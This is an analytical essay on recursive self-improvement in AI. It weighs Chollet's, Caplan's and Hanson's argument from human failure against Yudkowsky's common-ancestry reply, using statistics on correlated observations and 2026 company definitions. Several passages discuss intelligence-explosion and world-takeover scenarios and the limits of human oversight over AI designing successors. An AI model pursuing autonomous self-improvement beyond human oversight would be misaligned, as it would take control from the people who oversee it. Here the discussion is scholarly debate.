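# Can AI systems recursively improve themselves? The argument from human failure and the reply from common ancestry

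## What recursive self-improvement means and what is in dispute

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system helps produce a more capable version of itself or a successor, which then does the same. For artificial intelligence, the question is whether an AI system could design a better one, which would then design a better one still, and how far that could go.

No human has rebuilt a human brain to make it much smarter, and no animal has designed a more intelligent successor. Some people infer that AI systems will not design more capable successors either. This is the argument from human failure. The common-ancestry reply is that humans and animals inherited their brains from shared ancestors, so their failures are not independent evidence about a machine that engineers build in another way. The two sides disagree about whether the obstacle would stop any intelligence, whatever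 its material, or comes from the way evolution builds brains and passes them on.

Settling the dispute first requires deciding what "self", "improve" and "intelligence" mean. Each has several meanings, and under some of them humans have not failed at recursive self-improvement.

### Good's argument

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the idea of recursive self-improvement its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument builds on this definition in four steps.

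1. Suppose that an ultraintelligent machine exists. By definition it outdoes every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine outdoes every human at designing machines, and it can design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines can do the same, which leads to an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

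The argument needs step 2 because a machine that outperformed people at chess, law and chemistry but was hopeless at designing machines would not start a cycle of self-improvement. The premise is hard to deny, at least as far as it goes, since engineers do design things by thinking, even if they also need laboratories and factories.

Good wrote that the outcome would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't fully support step 3. He said the machine could design "even better machines", and for the loop to run, these must be better than the machine itself. That would follow if the machine were a better designer than the humans who designed it, and if a somewhat better designer could reach a better design. Good's definition doesn't establish the first assumption, because it compares the machine with people one at a time. The first ultraintelligent machine would very likely come from a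 large team drawing on decades of other people's work, and a machine could surpass every member of that team without surpassing the team as a whole. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave the argument a stricter form that makes the second assumption explicit.

The argument is also conditional. It describes what would follow if people built an ultraintelligent machine, which would require them to make something more intelligent than themselves.

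### Three claims, one compiler

Good's passage combines three claims that need separate support: that a designer can make something more capable than itself, that the product can in turn do the same, and that these repeated gains accelerate and carry capability far beyond the human level. The term "intelligence explosion" refers to the third.

A program can improve itself and then stop improving. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) describes a program that rewrites human-written source code to run faster. Suppose someone runs the program on its own source code. In his illustrative numbers, the first pass makes it perhaps 20 per cent faster, the second adds 3 per cent, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. The program ends up roughly 24 per cent faster (1.20 × 1.03 = 1.236) and stays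 there.

So a designer did make something more capable than itself. The product then made a small further improvement, and the process stopped, because the extra speed does not help the program recognise more kinds of inefficiency. Once it has removed the ones it can recognise, it has nothing left to remove.

Even if AI systems kept designing better successors forever, an intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow. If the first successor gains 10 points on some scale of capability and each later one gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points. A person can therefore expect AI to design better AI for many generations and still reject the intelligence explosion. Likewise, a good argument against the explosion does not rule out an AI system designing a better one.

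The argument from human failure, in its plain form, targets that first step, which makes it very ambitious. If it succeeds, it also defeats the other two claims, but even one more capable successor that AI systems produced by their own design would refute it, whatever happened afterwards.

### Altering oneself and designing a successor

Yampolskiy distinguishes three ways software can change itself. It can modify itself without getting better, as computer viruses do when they scramble their code to escape detection. It can tune itself within a fixed design, which usually brings quick gains at first and little after that. Or it can repeatedly replace its own algorithm with a different one, each version better than the last at producing the next. He counts only the third as recursive self-improvement, and in 2015 he knew of no working example. Adding memory or a faster processor does not qualify,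 because more hardware does not make a system better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to invent a faster kind of memory.

After a few such replacements, hardly any of the original code would remain, and Yampolskiy asks what "self" would then refer to. He suggests thinking of one system that tries to create a different system, better at achieving the same goals. This is successor design, which is what Good had in mind when he wrote of machines that design machines. Later retellings often blur the difference between designing a successor and rewriting oneself. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* presents Good's idea as a system intelligent enough to "rewrite itself".

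The difference between modifying oneself and designing a successor matters a good deal for the comparison with humans. A person who tried to rebuild their own brain would have to plan the operation with that same brain. They would have no spare copy, and a mistake would damage the brain they needed to fix it. The designer of a successor avoids this risk because the old system stays unchanged while engineers test the new one.

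AI development mostly follows this second pattern. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next one. Humans' failure to rewire their own brains is therefore direct evidence about self-alteration, but only indirect evidence about how AI companies build new models. A closer human parallel would be designing a child's brain or building a machine.

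### Who counts as the designer

The size of the "self" is also in dispute. The designer might be one person, one AI model, a research team, a company with its staff, models and data centres, or a whole civilisation with its libraries and schools. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) makes this his main question in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and argues that where people draw the boundary of a system affects what they think it can do.

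Whether humans have failed to recursively improve themselves depends on what counts as the system being improved. They have failed if the system is a single person's brain, or if it is parents and their children's brains. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter essay of November 2026 by an OpenAI employee, concedes that each generation leaves the next a stronger base of knowledge, but adds that people do not design their children's brains to be superior to their own.

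A team can, however, build a machine that is better than its makers at one task. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. It learned without any data from human games, by playing against itself millions of times, and within days it defeated earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players. Its makers had built something that played Go far better than they did, but AlphaGo Zero could not in turn design a better Go program, let alone a better AI researcher.

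Civilisation complicates the argument from human failure. People today can solve problems that nobody could solve a thousand years ago, partly because they have tools that earlier tools made possible. If the designer is civilisation as a whole, it has repeatedly helped produce a more capable version of itself. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that human brains stayed much the same while the knowledge around them grew. But this reply counts only improvements to the brain itself. Anyone who accepts that restriction for humans should also apply it to AI, and ask whether a model has improved apart from its software tools and the people who direct it, rather than compare a single human brain with an entire AI company.

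Yampolskiy distinguished direct recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications itself, from indirect recursive self-improvement, in which a human scientist and an AI program work together on the next program. He was reluctant to call the indirect kind "self-improvement" at all, because the process improves the AI but not the scientists.

### More capable at what?

"Intelligence" in this debate means performance across many tasks, which does not require consciousness or a humanlike mind. People often talk as if it were a single quantity, with mice low on the scale, humans higher and future machines higher still. This makes Good's argument easy to state, but it obscures two problems.

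There may be no definite answer to whether one system is more capable than another. Suppose that an old system scores 70 on programming and 70 on long-term planning, and that its successor scores 90 and 40. On a plain average the successor is worse, 65 against 70, but if programming counts three times as much as planning, it is better, 77.5 against 70. Yampolskiy acknowledges that in general-purpose software a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to say that the new version is an improvement. He falls back on machine versions of IQ tests. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik observes that young children learn fast and flexibly and, for the same reason, are poor long-term planners. She expects similar trade-offs in machines.

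The other problem is that an overall score can rise without any improvement in the abilities used to design AI, which the loop depends on. Salvaggio argues that much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method that strengthens whatever patterns of text lead to answers a program can check automatically. The method works well for code and mathematics, but it is much less suited to choosing which hypotheses are worth testing, or to seeing that an approach has failed and starting again. He concludes that progress on checkable tasks does not show progress on everything that self-improvement would need.

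That seems logically right, but a system does not have to surpass humans in all intellectual activities, the standard in Good's definition, to design a better AI system. It needs only the skills for that job, and much of the job is writing code.

### What companies and researchers meant by the term in 2026

By 2026, recursive self-improvement had moved from speculative essays into company plans and a stock-market filing, and the term had become less precise. *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) reported in May that two start-ups had named themselves after recursion while people still disagreed about what the phrase meant. In September, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times found the same disagreement among the leading companies. Some applied the term to any AI feedback on improving models, others only to AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously.

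Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a strict definition in June. *When AI builds itself* reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "We are not there yet". Scientific American paraphrased this definition more loosely, as systems that build their successors with "little human input".

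Looser uses of the term were common by the autumn. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", and that he meant researchers and models working together on the next models. Elon Musk had said in March that each of his company xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", but granted that the process was not yet fully automatic.

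Other definitions are based on speed. In an amended filing for its stock-market launch, Anthropic stated that it might soon reach its internal threshold for dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report on the filing, describes recursive self-improvement as AI help so effective that it sharply accelerates development. By that definition, people could still be in charge of every project. Anthropic also said in the filing that it did not currently expect to be able to hand the design of its next frontier models to Claude safely without meaningful human oversight, so it treats faster progress and full autonomy as separate.

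OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on AI self-improvement. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in this category and its companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that level. A preprint described in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* proposes five levels, from development led mostly by humans to systems that improve how they improve themselves. In the same article, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, sets a much stricter test. He says a system must also improve its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world.

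Researchers who want a technical criterion tend to look at whether gains help the system produce further gains. Wen (2026) requires this in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, and argues that repeated optimisation alone does not establish it. The compiler that speeds itself up and then stalls would presumably not qualify. Wen finds that existing systems can, in limited settings, improve the way they produce later updates, but that nobody has yet shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

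Hyperdimensional distinguishes between "weak recursion" and "strong recursion". In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it. In strong recursion, a technology autonomously plans and carries out the development of its successor. The essay finds ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion. Its test case is a November study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before on well-specified tasks. The essay suggests that human researchers very often do the specifying.

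The author works for a company with a stake in the answer, but the distinction is valid regardless of who makes it. Its weakness is that there may be no sharp line between weak and strong recursion. The physicist Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit critical of the race to build such systems. He reads Anthropic's figures as a steady movement towards full autonomy, with AI doing more and more of the research. If he is right, weak recursion could gradually become strong, with people specifying a little less each year.

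The definition also determines whether the human record is relevant. Humans have practised weak recursion since at least the Iron Age, so their record gives no reason to think that AI will fail at it. Hyperdimensional's author knows of no case of strong recursion in history, and he counts the human brain among the things that have not achieved it.

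## The argument that no intelligence has designed a greater one

In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the software engineer who created the neural-network library Keras, cited the absence of any self-improving mind as evidence against an intelligence explosion in AI. The economist Robin Hanson has made a similar argument from the record of companies and other organisations.

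### Chollet's essay

Chollet argued against the version of the intelligence explosion that starts with a "seed AI", a system only slightly better than people at general problem-solving.

Billions of people have lived, and none of them, working alone, has designed an intelligence greater than their own. Chollet argues, as part of his case, that if a single brain could do this within a lifetime, somebody would have done it by now.

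Chollet explains why people would fail before he gives this tally. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI", quotes much of the explanation in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit Yudkowsky co-founded. Chollet argues that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain placed in an octopus might not survive a few days, he says, because it comes with built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. Children who grow up without human company don't acquire language. And if brains decided everything, people with extremely high IQs would have extraordinary power over the world, which they don't. He compares improving the brain by itself to speeding up the conveyor belt in a factory and leaving the rest of the line as it was.

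Chollet argues that civilisation as a whole improves itself, because people make books, mathematics and computers that later people use to make better ones. He accepts that civilisation may eventually build AI more intelligent than a single human. But he thinks they will be able to develop AI greater than themselves "no more than any of us can". He expects these AIs to contribute to civilisation as people do, and civilisation to go on improving its AI at a roughly linear pace.

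This explanation is much weaker where Chollet uses the "no free lunch" theorem to conclude that general intelligence does not exist. Under the theorem, no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. But those include problems in worlds where, unlike ours, the past gives no clue to the future.

Yudkowsky illustrates the point with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time will predict better at first, but Laplace's rule will do nearly as well within a couple of hundred tosses. The rule also works for a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time. So one method can be more general than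 another in the world as it is. Humans, who have walked on the Moon, are more general than octopuses in the same sense.

The point about culture holds up better. A brain without culture achieves very little, but a better brain could still achieve more once it has that culture. An AI system wouldn't have to develop without culture either, since its makers could give it what people have written. Yudkowsky grants that any mind needs some experience to master a new problem, but objects that Chollet gives no reason to think it needs a lot.

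### Hanson on institutions, Caplan on individuals

Hanson extends the argument from brains to organisations. In March 2023, in Richard Hanania's interview *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, he said that any ordinary corporation is "a superintelligence of sorts". It can do far more than any one person, and it can improve itself. But corporations improve slowly, and none has improved fast enough to take over the world.

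Hanson explains the slow pace by the way people invest. They already use whatever is available to improve whatever they can, including code to improve code. When they find something that is easy to improve, they put money and effort into it until returns diminish and the next dollar earns about what it would earn anywhere else. The growth we see comes from people already pursuing the best opportunities they can find. Anyone who predicts vastly faster self-improvement therefore has to explain what much easier way of doing something important has suddenly been found.

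The economist Bryan Caplan applies the argument to individual people in a post on Econlib (2013). He writes that clever adults typically don't get cleverer as they age, and neither do clever people who devote their lives to studying intelligence. He asks, "If they can't do it, who can?" He adds that self-reinforcing processes level off in the real world, so even a creature that could repeatedly raise its own intelligence would gain less each time.

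Caplan's readers made two objections. Some argued that people have already raised their own intelligence through pencils, computers and well-run organisations. Others agreed that people have not, but argued that this does not matter because people have no good way to modify their brains, while a program might be able to edit its own source code.

Hanson's conclusion is narrower than Caplan's. In a 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, responding to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he found it plausible that machines would eventually outdo people at nearly every mental task. He rejected a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources grows within weeks from weaker than a single person to strong enough to take over the world. Hanson sees intelligence as just the ability to do many mental tasks well. That ability takes perhaps thousands of good modules,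 each suited to some part of the work, so "there's no one place to improve it". He says someone in the year 1000 who heard that industry was coming might similarly have pictured a blacksmith who forges himself an industry and waves it about in the town square.

Hanson had earlier likened a comprehensive theory of intelligence to a comprehensive theory of "betterness". In the comments on a 2011 Overcoming Bias post, one reader objected that nothing improves tea, cars and planets all at once, whereas many mental abilities may well share a mechanism that somebody could improve. The objection is reasonable, and Hanson's case is weaker if the reader is right about the mechanism.

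Hanson held to his view through the first years of large language models. In *Foom Update*, published on Overcoming Bias in May 2022, he wrote that the new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement". That observation is now out of date, since by late 2026 companies were using their models as an important input to the next ones, though largely under human direction. In *ai risk again*, published on the same blog in March 2023, he called a sudden explosion logically possible but very far from past experience.

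In the same post, however, Hanson expected that if past trends continue, the world economy will start to double every few months at some point in the next few centuries, compared with about every fifteen years now. He thought AI the most likely cause. It is hard to see how the economy could grow that fast without AI systems doing much of the work of improving AI, so Hanson is a poor authority for the claim that they will never design a more capable successor.

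Hanson's investment argument also covers only the opportunities that people have already found, using the kinds of workers they already have. A new kind of worker that can be as good as an engineer and costs little to copy would be the sort of easier way he asks for. Hanson can reply that other companies would soon have such workers too, so the whole world would speed up together. That is a good answer to someone who expects a single project to take over, but he would be conceding that the speedup happens.

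### The reasoning as an induction

The argument from human failure can take the form of a generalisation from past cases:

1. A very large number of intelligent beings have had the chance to design an intelligence greater than their own.
2. None of them did.
3. A future AI system will resemble them in whatever made them fail.
4. So a future AI system will very probably fail too.

Laplace's rule gives an idea of how strong this argument could be. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). If ten billion people have tried and failed, the chance is about one in ten billion. But this calculation treats each life as an independent trial with the same chance of success. If all the failures have one common cause, we learn hardly anything from the ten-billionth that we didn't learn from the first few. The common-ancestry reply builds on this possibility.

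The first premise is doubtful even without that reply. Most of those billions never tried to design a mind and lacked the tools to try. A farmer in 1400 had no computer or theory of computation. Suppose, for illustration, that ten thousand people have made a serious attempt. The rule then gives the next attempt a chance of about one in ten thousand, and gives a chance of about one in two that at least one of the next ten thousand attempts will succeed. (After n failures, the chance of at least one success in m further attempts is m/(n + m + 1).) With ten billion failures on record, the chance for the same ten thousand attempts would be about one in a million. The strength of the induction therefore depends heavily on how many people seriously tried, and the calculation still assumes that the odds stay the same as tools improve.

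Every invention also has an unbroken record of failure until somebody makes it. One of Caplan's readers asked whether he would have said "I'll believe it when I see it" about the first atom bomb. Yudkowsky argues similarly in the MIRI reply that the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets was no reason to infer that humans couldn't reach the Moon.

A defender can say that humans differ from chimpanzees in ways that matter for building rockets. That is surely true, but they then have to show premise 3, that AI systems do not differ from humans in ways that matter for designing AI. Counting more people cannot establish that premise, but Chollet's explanation might. If no individual mind, whatever it is made of, can do what takes a civilisation, then an AI would fail for the same reason that people have. That would be a general barrier, but nearly all the support for it would come from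 the explanation, and the billions of human failures would only illustrate it.

### The reasoning as an analogy

Other people reach the same conclusion by comparing a human with an AI of about human ability:

1. No human working alone can design an intelligence greater than a human's.
2. A human-level AI would be about as capable as a human.
3. What a mind can design depends on how capable it is, and not on its material, its speed or how many copies of it exist.
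4. So a human-level AI working alone could not design an intelligence greater than its own.

This version has the advantage of not needing a large sample. One human would be enough if we understood why that human could not do it. It depends instead on premise 3 and on what "human-level" covers.

A program that produced work exactly as good as a competent engineer's, but thought a thousand times faster, would do nearly three years of thinking in a day. If the program counts as human-level, premise 3 looks false, since three years of work can achieve things that one day cannot. If its speed makes it more than human-level, the argument doesn't cover it, and may not cover many of the AI systems that companies would want to build.

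Chollet's claim that even *superhuman* AIs will be unable to design a greater intelligence goes beyond what the analogy supports. It requires a further premise, that as designers become more capable, surpassing them gets harder at least as fast. This may be true, and models of diminishing returns bear on it directly. But all humans are at roughly the same level, so their failures cannot show how the difficulty changes for a designer well above that level.

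### Many copies of one AI

The most serious difficulty for Chollet's argument comes from combining his two main claims. He says that no individual can design an intelligence greater than its own, and that civilisation may well build an AI more intelligent than any individual. Suppose it does. The AI's owners could then put copies of it in the jobs of the programmers, mathematicians and chip designers who built it, and give them the same books, computers and laboratories. Each copy would do its job at least as well as the person it replaced. Since the original group built something more intelligent than any of its members, it is unclear why the copies couldn't do the same.

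This reasoning has one gap. If a person scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and civilisation builds an AI that scores 120, the human group only had to beat 100. Copies of the AI have to beat 120, and their extra 20 points may not make up for the added difficulty. But Chollet's principle that a group with good tools can produce what its members could not produce alone is not restricted to groups of humans. The copies would also need to succeed only once to refute the plain form of the argument from human failure.

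Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a single AI might design a greater one. He points out that evolution did not shape humans to build AI, whereas an AI might have a larger and faster brain, a direct connection to its own programming tools, and a special talent for computer science. He thinks Chollet relies on the general premise that no single agent can get much further alone on a problem civilisation has worked hard on. Chess is a counterexample, because the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go is another, because AlphaGo Zero surpassed human play in only three days. So Chollet has to explain why the premise would hold for designing AI.

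He does need to answer that, though the examples prove less than Yudkowsky suggests. Chess and Go have fixed rules, and a program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one. Most decisions in AI research can't be scored this way. AlphaGo Zero also did without civilisation's knowledge of *Go*, but it depended completely on civilisation's knowledge of computer science, because human engineers designed its learning method and chips.

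Yudkowsky's other example is a chess game that Kasparov won in 1999 against thousands of people, who coordinated their moves on an online forum and were led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky takes this to show how badly human brains combine, presumably because speech carries so little information between them. But if thousands of players add so little to the best of them, thousands of copies of an AI may also add little to a single copy, unless they can cooperate better than people do.

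AI systems may be able to recursively improve themselves, because software can copy what another program has learned, while every human child has to start learning from nothing. Hanson's account of human success makes this advantage look important. In a passage of his book *The Age of Em* that Luke Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, he argues that humans outcompeted other primates mainly by sharing culture, and that a small difference in brains may have been enough to cross a threshold. Know-how accumulates above such a threshold, while below it each generation loses about as much as it gains. Hanson uses this point to argue against the idea that slightly better brains bring vastly better performance. But it also implies that a modest improvement in how minds share knowledge could have very large effects, and software that can be copied should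 be good at sharing knowledge.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak expected to dislike Chollet's essay but agreed with parts of it. He accepts that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals changed history, and mentions the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. He also accepts a modest form of the argument from copies, that simulating even average humans in greater numbers and at greater speed would accelerate scientific discovery. But he expects progress to come instead from people continuing to use better tools to build better tools, which is close to Chollet's picture of civilisation improving itself.

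Barak disagrees with Chollet about the pace of scientific progress. He thinks it has been accelerating, because discoveries help to produce further discoveries, as when quantum physics helps engineers build the computers on which physicists then run simulations. Yudkowsky broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has looked linear, but he blames human bureaucracies and would not expect a unified AI to have the same problem. He also cites the growth of world output as a clear case of exponential progress. This counts against Chollet's claim that real systems don't grow exponentially, although output is not the same as problem-solving ability. The disagreement matters because even if civilisation is the only thing that improves itself, its improvement could still accelerate.

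### The best answer open to Chollet

Chollet could give up the claim that AIs will be no more able to outdo themselves than we are, and rely instead on another argument in his essay, that when one part of a system improves itself, the other parts become bottlenecks. Civilisation includes power stations, chip factories and experiments that can't be rushed. Copies of an AI can replace the people, but they can't immediately replace all these other parts.

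In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no chance to do new physics or biology experiments. He suggests that progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for their computers. If we divide their work into thinking and waiting, a 50-fold gain means that waiting takes up about 2 per cent of the time today. If it took up half, even infinitely fast researchers could at most double the pace. The speedup therefore depends a good deal on how AI researchers actually spend their time, which people can measure.

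Chollet could add that a thousand copies of one researcher are less varied than a thousand different researchers. The copies have the same training and are likely to miss the same things, whereas civilisation draws on people who grew up in different places and learned different trades. This seems a real weakness of the copying argument as it stands, though developers could reduce it by training the copies differently, at some cost.

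Both replies, however, concede that if AI systems can do the work of a civilisation, held back only by slow experiments and a lack of variety, then they can design more capable successors. The open question is how quickly. Chollet himself expects civilisation to use its AIs to keep extending what AI can do. With this answer he could still argue against the intelligence explosion, but his case would rest on evidence about computers, experiments and cooperation, and hardly at all on the failure of billions of people to design a greater mind.

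## The reply that all known minds share one evolutionary origin

The billions of people Chollet counts all had much the same brain. According to the common-ancestry reply, something in that shared inheritance may have made them all fail. The strength of this reply depends on how similar the known minds are and how much one can learn from many similar cases.

### A small region of the possible minds

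In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces the idea of a "space of possible minds" to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. The space contains every mind that could exist, and the minds that do exist are a few points in it. Yampolskiy treats every mind as software and argues that there are infinitely many possible minds.

In his reply to Chollet for MIRI, Yudkowsky describes humans as "one tiny little dot" in this space. He compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and slightly different ornaments. He bases this on the way sexual reproduction mixes genes.

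Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each of them. The chance that a given person has all ten is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. Someone who carries one of the genes has only about a one in 500 chance of having the other nine, so the gene rarely helps its carriers and natural selection barely favours it. A person with all ten also passes on only a random half of their genes, so their children will probably lack some of the ten.

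A complex ability therefore has to spread one part at a time, and each part has to be useful alongside the parts that nearly everyone already has. By the time the whole ability exists, practically everyone in the species has it, except where some part is missing or broken. Einstein could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack, and his brain was not a hundred times larger than normal or ten thousand times faster.

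This argument allows for large differences in what people achieve. Many genes that each change the brain slightly can add up, and the gap between an ordinary mathematician and John von Neumann mattered. But the argument gives a good reason to think that the billions of human lives Chollet cites were all trials of one design.

A general barrier to self-improvement could exist however large the space of possible minds is. A single exception would disprove a claim about every possible mind, and infinitely many minds leave plenty of room for one, but some claims still hold for all of them. For example, Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A general barrier to self-improvement, if there is one, would be a limit of this kind and would apply to every possible mind.

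Most possible minds are also irrelevant in practice, because nobody will be able to build them. In the comments on MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012), a thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked which AIs people could invent in the near future. That set is much smaller than the set of possible AIs. Its members may also be fairly similar to human minds, since their inventors are human and most of the material the inventors work with comes from humans.

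### The chimpanzee comparison

Yudkowsky usually asks people who argue that superhuman intelligence is impossible why their argument doesn't also rule out humans being much more capable than chimpanzees. The question is a good test of proposed general barriers. For example, Chollet wrote that a brain with smarter parts will have more trouble coordinating them. That may be true, but it was presumably just as true when human brains grew larger than those of other apes, and humans still became far more capable.

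Yudkowsky's point about chimpanzees and rockets is stronger because humans and chimpanzees are so closely related, sharing about 95 per cent of their genetic material by his figure. If a long record of failure among apes was a poor guide to what a close relative could do, it is hard to see why such a record should be a good guide to what a machine could do.

A fair objection is that we remember the human case because it is the exception. An observer who predicted that each new species of ape or monkey would fail to build rockets would have been right every time but once. So the comparison shows that past failures do not prove success impossible, but it does not show that success is likely.

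Humans evolved without any ape designing them, so the comparison with chimpanzees shows that brains better than a chimpanzee's are possible, but not whether a mind can design one better than itself. Neither humans nor chimpanzees have done so yet. The comparison is therefore a good reply to someone who thinks human ability is close to the maximum, but a weaker one to someone who accepts that greater minds are possible and doubts that any mind can design one greater than itself.

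### Why related species are not separate observations

Biologists faced the same problem when they drew conclusions from comparing species. Joseph Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, explained it with an imaginary study of brain size and body size in eight species. If all eight split from a common ancestor at the same moment and then evolved separately, each species gives separate evidence about how the two traits change together. But suppose the eight are four pairs of close relatives. The species in each pair resemble each other mostly because they were a single species until recently, so the researcher has close to four independent observations.

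Felsenstein's worst case has 40 species in two groups of 20. A standard test finds a significant relationship between the two traits, but there is no relationship within either group. The test result comes from the difference between the two groups' averages, which act as two points, and a straight line can always be drawn through two points. Felsenstein calculated that the 40 species were worth closer to 3 independent observations than to 40.

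A larger or more random sample does not solve the problem. Felsenstein imagined two species that each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species. A biologist who picks 50 of the 200 at random will probably find a significant relationship, though there are really only two cases to compare. Chollet's billions of people resemble these daughter species, so we learn very little about other kinds of minds by counting more of them.

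The statistician Cécile Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, calculated how much information can be lost on real family trees. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For estimating a trait in the common ancestor, 49 mammal species had an effective sample size of 6.11, and 25 plant species had one of 5.54. Ané also proved that the effective sample size has a ceiling. If k branches leave the root of the tree, the shortest of them has length t, and the distance from the root to the living species is T, then the effective sample size is at most kT/t. With two branches, the shorter one lasting a quarter of the total time, the ceiling is 2 × 4 = 8, however many species descend from them.

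These figures depend on what one wants to know. *Phylogenetic effective sample size* (Bartoszek, 2015) compares three definitions and finds that they disagree, partly because Ané's measures only how precisely one can estimate an average. A defender of the argument from human failure can ask instead how often an evolving lineage comes to design greater minds. The ancestors of mice and elephants separated tens of millions of years ago, and each lineage has had its own chance to change since then. For this question, the many branches of the tree are many chances, and common ancestry doesn't cancel the evidence that none of them led to such a designer.

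I think the defender is right that evolution very rarely produces such designers, if it ever does.

 

But every branch began with an animal brain and changed it through mutation and selection. AI companies start from something else and change it by other means, so the rarity of such designers in evolution is only indirect evidence about what their systems will do.

The record is even less useful for finding out why everyone failed. Bartoszek repeats a point that the biologists Martins and Hansen made in 1996, that for traits a species either has or lacks, the effective sample size cannot be greater than the number of times the trait changed independently. Having designed a greater mind is such a trait, and as far as anyone knows, no species has ever acquired it. Felsenstein's remedy was to study the differences between relatives, since these depend only on what happened after the relatives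 separated, but here there are no differences to study. All animals share the failure, but they also share many other features, from having living cells to obeying the laws of physics, and without a successful relative to compare them with, we can't tell which of these features matter.

Felsenstein allowed one exception, for traits that respond almost instantly to natural selection. A species' ancestry no longer influences such a trait, so each species provides independent evidence. He doubted that this happens often, and it seems very unlikely for anything as complicated as the ability to design minds.

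### How many independent failures there are

A simple formula gives a feel for the size of the effect. Suppose that there are n observations and that any two of them have the same correlation r, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always agree. Then

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Yang, Remmers and colleagues, in *Effective Sample Size*, derive this formula for genetic studies that include several members of one family. The average of n independent measurements has a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one measurement. If the measurements have a positive correlation r with each other, the variance of the average is larger, σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements whose average would have this larger variance. The formula is a special case of one in *Effective Sample Size for Functional Spatial Data* (Alegría, Gómez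 and colleagues, 2026), which divides n² by the sum of all the pairwise correlations, including each observation's correlation of 1 with itself.

Siblings have a correlation of 0.5 in the gene counts that Yang and colleagues study. Two siblings therefore count as 1.33 independent people, and three count as 1.5. Even an unlimited number would count as no more than 2, because all their copies of a gene come from the four their parents carry, two each.

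Similarly, 1,000 species whose failures have a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 2 independent failures (1,000/500.5). Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of success at the next attempt is 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 independent failures, but 1 in 4 after two.

| Correlation between any two failures | 1,000 failures count as | Chance of success next | Chance after 10 billion failures |
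|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.01 | 91 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 102 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |

For large samples, the effective size approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between cases. Even if r is only 0.01, ten billion failures provide about as much evidence as a hundred independent ones. Supporters of Chollet's argument can rely on the number of people who have lived only if the correlation is practically zero.

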